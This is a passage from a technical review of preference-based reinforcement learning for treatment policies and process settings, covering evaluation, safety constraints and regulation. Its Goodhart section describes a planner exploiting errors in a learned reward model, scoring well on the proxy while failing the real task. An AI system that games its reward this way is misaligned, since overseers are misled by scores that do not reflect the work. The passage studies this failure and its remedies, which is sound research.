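That is how the method should behave, but it doesn't confirm that the weights were right. A questionnaire about attitudes can rank patients without showing which of them value the two outcomes equally. The program sets the point of equal value by assuming how preferences are distributed among patients. If most patients care mainly about symptoms, many of the weights will be too low.

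### More outcomes and longer treatment

In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) present LUQ-Learning, a method that handles any number of outcomes and several decisions in a row. They argue that ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning doesn't suit clinical trials, because each patient experiences only one course of treatment and has nothing to compare it with. This is true of most trials, but in crossover trials each patient tries both treatments.

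If **E** is the list of a patient's weights and **Y** the list of outcomes, the expected value of treatment *a* after history *H* is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{E}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}\mid H,a]=\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{E}\mid H]^{\top}\;\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{Y}\mid H,a]$$

If the patient's history, including the questionnaires, already captures any influence of preferences on treatment and outcomes, the program can fit separate models of preferences and outcomes and multiply their predictions. It finds the best final decision first, then works backwards to the earlier ones.

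The estimated weight may still be uncertain. Suppose a patient's weight on efficacy could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, with an average of 0.65. Drug A from the example above would score 66 on average and drug B 63.5. But drug A could score as low as 56, while drug B would score at least 61. Zitovsky and colleagues offer a cautious version of their method that would choose drug B for this reason.

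LUQ-Learning was tested on simulated data modelled on a two-stage trial for chronic back pain. Patients chose between described scenarios, ranked three outcomes and rated their satisfaction. The table shows the average gain in preference-weighted outcome compared with the treatments that patients received in the simulated trial.

| Method | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences known | 0.190 | 0.303 |
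| LUQ-Learning | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating only | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, equal weights achieved 90% of what was possible with perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, and LUQ-Learning closed about a third of the remaining gap. With 4,800 patients, maximising the final satisfaction rating did best, which is odd because a method that knows the true preferences should be hard to beat.

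Repeated questionnaires made individual weights more useful. In a second simulation with 600 patients, LUQ-Learning closed 18% of the gap between using equal weights and knowing patients' preferences when there were two decisions, and 48% when there were eight.

Zhong and Wang's APP-RL also allows preferences to change between decisions. In their epilepsy example, a student living in a city might give up driving to keep a clear head, and reverse that choice after moving to the suburbs. The method accepts questions with more than two answers and produces a decision tree that a clinician can read.

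In a simulation with 300 patients and two treatments, APP-RL found the best treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for Butler and colleagues' method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 97% and 77%. The true rule was itself a small decision tree, which favours APP-RL over the linear models it was compared with. In a two-stage simulation, accuracy fell from about 92% to 82% when the true rule wasn't a tree.

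A more serious limitation is that patients' preferences didn't affect which treatment was best in the comparison with Butler and colleagues. The best treatment depended on two measured characteristics, and Zhong and Wang constructed the outcomes so that this treatment had the higher weighted total whatever the patient preferred. The test therefore shows that APP-RL can find a treatment rule, but not that it gives different treatments to patients who differ only in their preferences.

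### Trade-offs inferred from clinicians' choices

If there is no questionnaire, a program can search for the weights that make clinicians' past choices look most sensible. Kosorok and colleagues describe such a method, in which they assume that clinicians usually, but not always, choose what is best for the patient.

How often clinicians are right matters a great deal. In a simulation with 100 patients, the best possible policy had a value of 1.90. Using the inferred weights gave 1.88 when clinicians were right 80% of the time and 1.75 when they were right 60% of the time. Ignoring the less important outcome altogether gave 1.77, slightly better than using weights inferred from the less reliable clinicians.

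*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* applied this approach to people with bipolar disorder, for whom antidepressants may relieve depression but trigger mania. The inferred trade-off between the two differed between patients (*p* < 0.001). This is evidence against using a single weight for everyone, if the clinicians were responding to what their patients wanted and not just following their own habits.

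### Conflicting labels from patients and clinicians

PiPrO, the method of Templin and colleagues, takes labels from two groups at once. They simulated 10,000 cases, each with a single true outcome such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. A language model turned two descriptions of each case, one written for the community and one for physicians, into lists of numbers. A small neural network produces a score from each list, and the program mixes the two scores:

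$$\text{prediction score}=\alpha\cdot\text{community score}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{physician score}$$

Community labels covered every case, but some were randomly wrong. Physician labels covered only some cases and were biased towards the patient taking the medicine. The program learned α by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the labels.

α shifted towards the physicians when community labels became noisier, and towards the community when physician labels became more biased. When both got worse, it stayed near 0.5.

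The learned α tended to move close to 0 or 1 when only one group's labels were poor, but this didn't give the most accurate predictions. When Templin and colleagues tried fixed values of α, the prediction error was lowest between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions they tested. Rewarding a program for agreement with its judges can therefore make it less accurate.

The study also provides less evidence about conflicting values than its aim suggests. Both groups labelled the same fact, so when they disagreed, at least one label was wrong. Patients and providers can rank a drug's attributes differently without either being wrong. A single α for all cases also couldn't represent a patient who defers to her doctor on liver damage but not on how often she takes a pill. No real patients or physicians took part, and PiPrO predicted outcomes instead of choosing treatments.

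### Whose preferences should count?

Averaging is the best choice when judges want the same thing and make independent mistakes. If three inspectors each identify the better housing 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. A plant also has to choose one setting for each production run, even if its operators disagree. The back-pain simulation suggests that averaging can be hard to beat even when people's values differ, as long as they don't differ too much.

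Modelling judges separately makes sense when each is consistent but they disagree with one another. However, it divides a small number of answers among many models. With 100 answers from ten operators, each operator's model would have only ten. Butler and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using one outcome model for all patients and estimating just one number for each patient. A plant could learn from all its operators how settings affect warping and surface finish, then estimate how each operator weighs the two. It would still have to decide whose weights to use, and someone who knows what customers return may be a better choice than whoever is on shift.

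The program can also leave the trade-off open, as Lizotte and colleagues did with several reward functions. In *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes*, Laber and Lizotte (2013) likewise recommend a set of treatments at each decision. Both drugs in the example above would be in the set, and the patient could choose after hearing what each is likely to do, so nobody would need to infer her weights from a questionnaire.

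Some evidence suggests that patients do better when they get the treatment they prefer. The olanzapine study cites an analysis in which depressed patients who received their preferred treatment scored 4.6 points better on a depression scale than patients assigned at random (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 9.2). Other studies found no such link.

For most decisions about chronic illness, it seems best to predict the outcomes from pooled data and let the patient weigh them. This works less well for a series of decisions, because the value of today's choice depends on what the patient will choose later. It also requires a patient who can choose. Someone in septic shock usually can't, so the hospital has to base the trade-off on the patient's earlier wishes, the family's judgement or a policy it set in advance.

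## How can a learned policy be tested and kept safe?

When two policies are judged by the same reward function, engineers can rank them by running both and adding up the rewards. In preference-based learning, each policy usually has its own learned reward and does well on it. For example, if two hospitals each learn a dosing policy from their own clinicians' comparisons and score both policies with both rewards, each policy may score higher on its own hospital's reward, leaving it unclear which is better.

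| | Hospital A's reward | Hospital B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's policy | 10 | 4 |
| Hospital B's policy | 7 | 9 |

Each hospital concludes that its own policy is better. Adding up the rows would not show which policy is better, because a learned reward has an arbitrary zero and scale.

Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem. One is outcomes that everybody accepts, such as survival or the weight of scrap, reported separately. The other is new comparisons by judges whose answers did not train either policy. A plant could run the old and new policies on alternate days and have an inspector compare housings without being told which policy made them. A hundred comparisons would give the new policy's win rate to within about ten percentage points.

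A hospital can't test a new policy live without treating patients under it. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes such testing as rarely feasible because of the risk. Researchers therefore first estimate a policy's performance from patient records.

### How few patients count

A common method of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) applies a version of it to intensive-care records. For patients with the same number of decisions *T*, the estimate is

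$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where *R*ᵢ is patient *i*'s outcome, π is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and π_b is the probability that the clinicians would.

Suppose clinicians give a high dose to 20% of similar patients and the new policy would give it to 60%. A patient who received the high dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and one who didn't gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. When a patient's treatment involves several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them.

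If the new policy always recommends one particular action, a patient who received any other action at any point gets a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 1,000 patients would, on average, have a nonzero weight.

| Decisions | Clinicians agree with the policy 80% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 500 |
| 3 | 512 | 125 |
| 5 | 328 | 31 |
| 10 | 107 | 1 |
| 18 | 18 | 0.004 |

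Three days of sepsis treatment in four-hour steps involve 18 decisions. At 50% agreement, even the 25,370 stays in the discharge-summary study would probably not contain a single usable patient. (That study used a regression on the distance between doses instead.)

When the weights are nonzero but unequal, researchers report the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². Four patients with weights of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have an effective sample size of 1.5, because the first patient largely determines the estimate.

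Lee et al. (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They tested a sepsis policy on 500 patients and found an effective sample size of 1.9. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though they had capped the most extreme ratios. They therefore treat the figure as a warning about the data and rely on a different estimator.

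Even two treatment decisions per patient can be too many to test a policy reliably. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs that prevent blood clots in 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. With one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge, the effective sample size was about 94.

### An improvement that came from the reward

Both studies used fitted Q-evaluation, which doesn't need these weights. It starts at the last decision and fits a model that predicts the reward from the patient's state and treatment. It then works backwards, adding to each earlier reward the predicted value of what the new policy would do next. The method uses every patient's data, but its prediction for a rarely used treatment is still a guess.

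The method also needs a reward, so any error in the reward affects the result. Rhee's first reward was based mainly on disability and death after three months. With that reward, the new policy appeared slightly better than the physicians, by 0.0069 (*p* = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the apparent gain to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002).

But a patient who arrives with a severe stroke will probably be more disabled three months later whatever the treatment. Rhee predicted each outcome from the patient's condition on arrival and subtracted the prediction from the reward. With both parts of the reward corrected, the gain fell to 0.0025 (*p* = 0.29). This shows that a very small *p*-value can come from a reward that mostly measures how ill patients were on arrival. It doesn't prove that the policy was useless, because the correction may also remove some of a treatment's real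 effect.

A reward model fitted to comparisons of different patients can have the same fault. Before using such a model to evaluate a policy, a hospital could check how well the patient's condition on arrival predicts the learned total reward.

The learner's own predictions are even worse evidence. In Rhee's experiments, the predicted gain was 5 to 131 times the gain estimated by fitted Q-evaluation. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) recommends reporting several estimators, the effective sample size and a simple clinical baseline, and warns that estimators can agree because they share the same wrong assumptions.

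### An accurate reward model that fails

A reward model can predict a judge's answers almost perfectly and still mislead a policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer.

The starting policy copied ten demonstrations and opened the drawer every time. At each step, a planner made 256 random variations of this policy's plan, simulated each one 20 steps ahead and scored it with a reward model. It then took a weighted average of the plans and carried out the first action. In a "hard" search, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plan. The planner used the true simulator, so it predicted the dynamics without error.

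One of the researchers judged 300 pairs of clips to train the reward model, which then predicted 97% of held-out judgements correctly. When the planner searched hard using this model, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs because the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. When the planner used the true reward instead, the drawer opened every time.

The likely reason is the 55 pairs that the judge couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened when they left out those 55 pairs, but leaving out 55 random pairs did no such harm. The planner has to choose among slight variations of one plan, so it needs the order of close pairs, which people find hardest to judge. A test on held-out answers mostly checks the easy pairs.

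Another reward model, trained on 500 answers from a scripted judge, was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true reward. An engineer should therefore test a reward model on the kind of choices the new policy will make, by asking a judge to rank some of them.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a search can safely rely on an imperfect reward model. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best *k* of *N* plans, the gain that it can guarantee is

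$$\hat\Delta-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}$$

where Δ̂ is the gain that the reward model predicts and σ is the spread of the model's errors across the plans. Suppose the predicted scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best of 256 plans scores about 2.8 above average, but the guarantee is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. The best 64 plans average 1.27 above the mean, and their guarantee is 1.27 − 0.5 × 1.73 = +0.4. These are worst cases, so the top plan may still turn out well. But a plan that stands out from hundreds of others is also the one most likely to owe its score to an error.

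### Remedies and what they cost

The table shows how often the drawer opened with a hard search and with several remedies.

| Method | 500 scripted answers | 300 human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search with pessimism | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Hard search, half of the answers about the planner's own runs | 8 of 10 | Not reported |
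| Both of these remedies | 10 of 10 | Not reported |
| Search limited by 100 extra comparisons | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Pessimism here means subtracting the disagreement among five reward models from the score. It needs no further human judgements, but it can rule out good unfamiliar actions. It also fails when all the models share a mistake. In these experiments, the disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

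Asking the judge about the new policy's runs addresses the cause, because the judge sees the behaviour that the reward model overrates. When half of the 500 answers were about the new policy and pessimism was added, the arm did as well as with 2,000 answers about old runs. The drawback is that somebody has to run a policy that may be bad. In a plant this produces scrap, and a hospital would have to use simulated patients, where the simulator may be wrong too.

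The last remedy uses 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to decide how much to search. It was the safest, but with the human answers it set the amount of search to zero, so the 300 comparisons had no effect on the result. In the table, the 100 pairs were ranked by the true reward. When the person who had trained the reward model ranked them instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 when the other researcher ranked them. Someone other than the person whose answers trained a reward model should therefore check it.

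A hard constraint prevents the policy from taking certain actions. An insulin program might have a maximum dose, and a press a maximum melt temperature, whatever the reward model predicts. Zhao argues that hospitals should not express such exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a learner can accept the penalty when other rewards outweigh it. Zhao adds that limiting average harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe. Hard constraints reduce performance near the limit and protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

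### Why equal weights neglect disasters

Suppose a clinician compares 200 pairs of insulin records, and only two pairs include severe low blood sugar. A reward model that gets only those two wrong still predicts 99% of the clinician's choices correctly.

Wirth and colleagues write the total loss as a weighted sum,

$$L=\sum_i \alpha_i L_i$$

where *L*ᵢ is the loss for comparison *i* and αᵢ is its importance. They point out that comparisons involving high-risk trajectories may need more weight if the aim is to prevent major accidents, but that all the methods available in 2017 weighted every comparison equally. If the two comparisons with severe lows had a weight of 50 each, they would make up about a third of the total weight. One wrong answer about a severe low would then also count 50 times, so it would make sense to have a second clinician check those answers.

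Comparisons can show that a crash or a scrape is worse than a clean run, but not how much worse. Suppose that out of 100 robot runs, 95 are clean and have no penalty, four are scrapes with a penalty of 10 each, and one is a crash with a penalty of 500. The average penalty is 5.4. A model that ranks all the runs correctly but gives the crash a penalty of 20 would estimate the average at 0.6.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that this kind of underestimate can make policies break their safety limits. In their method, the judge compares trajectories and also labels each one safe or unsafe. An ordinary model only has to give unsafe trajectories an estimated cost *Ĉ* above zero. Theirs uses the loss

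$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}}$$

for each unsafe trajectory, which pushes the cost well past a margin δ. With δ = 1 and an estimated cost of 1, the loss is 0.69, compared with 0.31 without the margin, so training raises the cost further.

They trained simulated robots to move among obstacles, with a limit on the average cost of each run.

| Task | Limit | Cost without the margin | Cost with the margin |
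|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Pushing an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Pressing a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The robots earned somewhat less reward with the margin, especially when pushing an object. A margin of 2 instead of 1 made them too cautious. The method assumes error-free answers, and the limit applies to the average, so a single run can still exceed it.

Another approach is to judge a policy by its worst outcomes. The conditional value at risk at 5%, for example, is the average result in the worst 5% of cases. *RA-PbRL* (2024) builds this measure into preference-based learning and describes two policies that would receive identical preferences but differ under one version of the measure.

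A loss function cannot correct for an accident that never appears in the data, and a plant would have to run a press for a long time to observe a rare one. If the press completes 300 runs without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 1% per run at 95% confidence.

### Keeping trials within known limits

Safe exploration means trying new actions only within the range that is known, or can be shown, to be acceptable. A simple version for the press uses a Gaussian process to predict peak pressure, which a sensor measures. Suppose the pressure limit is 900 bar and the plant has always run at 235 °C.

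1. The program predicts 860 bar at 238 °C, give or take 30. Even the upper end is within the limit, so the program may try this temperature.
2. At 245 °C it predicts 870 bar, give or take 50. The upper end is 920, so the program may not try it yet.
3. The trial at 238 °C narrows the uncertainty at 245 °C to 24 bar. The upper end is now 894, and 245 °C becomes available.

The operator's comparisons show which permitted temperature is best, but they can't set the limit. For that, the program needs a sensor or a separate answer to the question "Was this run acceptable?" C-GLISp, for example, collects such answers.

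This approach depends on the model's error bars being right, and it can miss good settings. If the best temperature lies beyond a range that the program can't show to be safe, the program will never reach it.

### Asking about danger without entering it

People often know that an action is dangerous without seeing anyone try it. In *Learning safe behaviour via justified human preferences and hypothetical queries*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to train a robot to cross an island without falling into the water.

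Before moving in an unfamiliar place, the robot proposes two actions. The person says which is better and warns the robot if either would be catastrophic (a "justification"). If there is a warning, the robot asks "hypothetical queries" about other actions it could take from the same place, such as "Would going left be safe?", until it has found enough safe ones. It then carries out the best safe action.

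The program also learns more strongly from a preference that comes with a safety warning, because the target probability is 1 instead of the usual 0.75. If the program gives the preferred action a probability of 50%, it learns twice as strongly from a preference with a warning as from an ordinary one. It stops learning from an ordinary preference once the policy is three times as likely to choose the better action as the worse one, but it never stops learning from a preference with a warning.

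Kazantzidis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials of each method with a scripted teacher. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot fell into the water at least once during training. The cautious version asked the teacher more often.

| Method | Cautious version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 6.1% | 23.5% |
| With justifications | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| With justifications and hypothetical queries | 2.0% | 9.8% |

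On average, a standard reinforcement learner fell in 16.5 times before it found the best route. The further improvement from hypothetical queries was statistically significant in the relaxed version but not in the cautious one.

The extra questions took people little time. Forty participants trained a small real robot, and those who had practised needed about four minutes with either new method. Giving a preference took 3.8 seconds on average, and answering a hypothetical query took 2.5 seconds. These sessions replayed trials without accidents, so they measured convenience, not safety. The researchers also excluded the two participants who made the most mistakes, although mistakes would matter most in a plant.

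Hypothetical queries depend on the judge knowing the answer. Anyone can see that a step to the left leads into water. A clinician can probably say that 40 units of insulin would be dangerous for a particular patient, but may not know whether 9 units would be.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, from the same group, lets people view dangerous situations inside a learned simulator. A person drives a simulated car for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, then compares pairs of clips and says whether each clip is safe. With 500 comparisons, adding the safety answers significantly reduced driving on grass, although the car drove more slowly. Safety held up when 60% of the comparisons were wrong, but the method failed when more than about 15% of the safety answers were wrong.

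The simulator can only show dangers like those in its training data, which included 600 recorded drives with some deliberate mistakes. Hospital records already contain bad outcomes, but a plant would need records of past faults or a few controlled failures that damage nothing expensive.

### What regulators require

A policy that keeps learning may no longer be the one a regulator approved. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this with predetermined change control plans. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. Updates that follow the plan do not need a new application, but changes outside it, such as a new use for the device, generally do.

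If an insulin program refits its reward model every month, the plan would have to state which tests each new policy must pass. A higher learned reward would be a poor test because refitting also changes the reward. The manufacturer could instead set limits on episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and require that independent clinicians prefer the new policy's results.

The EU's AI Act similarly says that changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which would require a new assessment. High-risk systems also need risk management, data governance, records of their operation and human oversight. If they keep learning after sale, the provider has to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

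The EU postponed these high-risk duties in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to others from August 2028. The Commission had proposed the later date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, so that date probably applies to a dosing program. In the commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that the EU has only given itself more time.

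The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is the more immediate law for the press. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A self-learning control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. A program that only adjusts housing quality and can't change the guards or pressure limits would probably not need the outside assessment, which is a practical reason to keep the safety functions separate from the learned policy.

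### Evidence from real use

Preference-based learning has been used on real people and machines mainly to tune devices and settings. In small studies in clinics or laboratories, patients with spinal implants, healthy people in exoskeletons, and operators of an extruder and a sealing robot have tried settings that an algorithm chose from comparisons.

The treatment policies described above, which adapt drugs or doses over time, come from simulations or past records. Evidence from actual interventions is also limited for reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards. Zhao describes healthcare research as having many policies but little evidence of this kind. Studies of phone messages that encourage exercise or remind people to take medicine are further ahead, because researchers can safely randomise each message. However, many measure only the immediate response, such as a short walk, and not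 lasting health.

Zhao sets out a sequence of tests for a preference-learned policy. Researchers first check the policy on records and simulations, then run it silently to see what it recommends without affecting anyone. Next, it gives limited advice to clinicians, and finally it goes through a controlled trial. A silent run can reveal dangerous or absurd recommendations, but it can't show whether patients would do better, because nobody follows the advice.

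Once clinicians see the policy's advice, they will accept some of it, change some and ignore the rest, so a trial measures the policy and the clinicians together. A good policy may make no difference if busy staff dismiss its alerts, and a poor one may look harmless because experienced doctors keep overruling it. The trial should record every override, and monitoring should continue after the policy enters routine use, since both the patients and the clinicians' habits will change.
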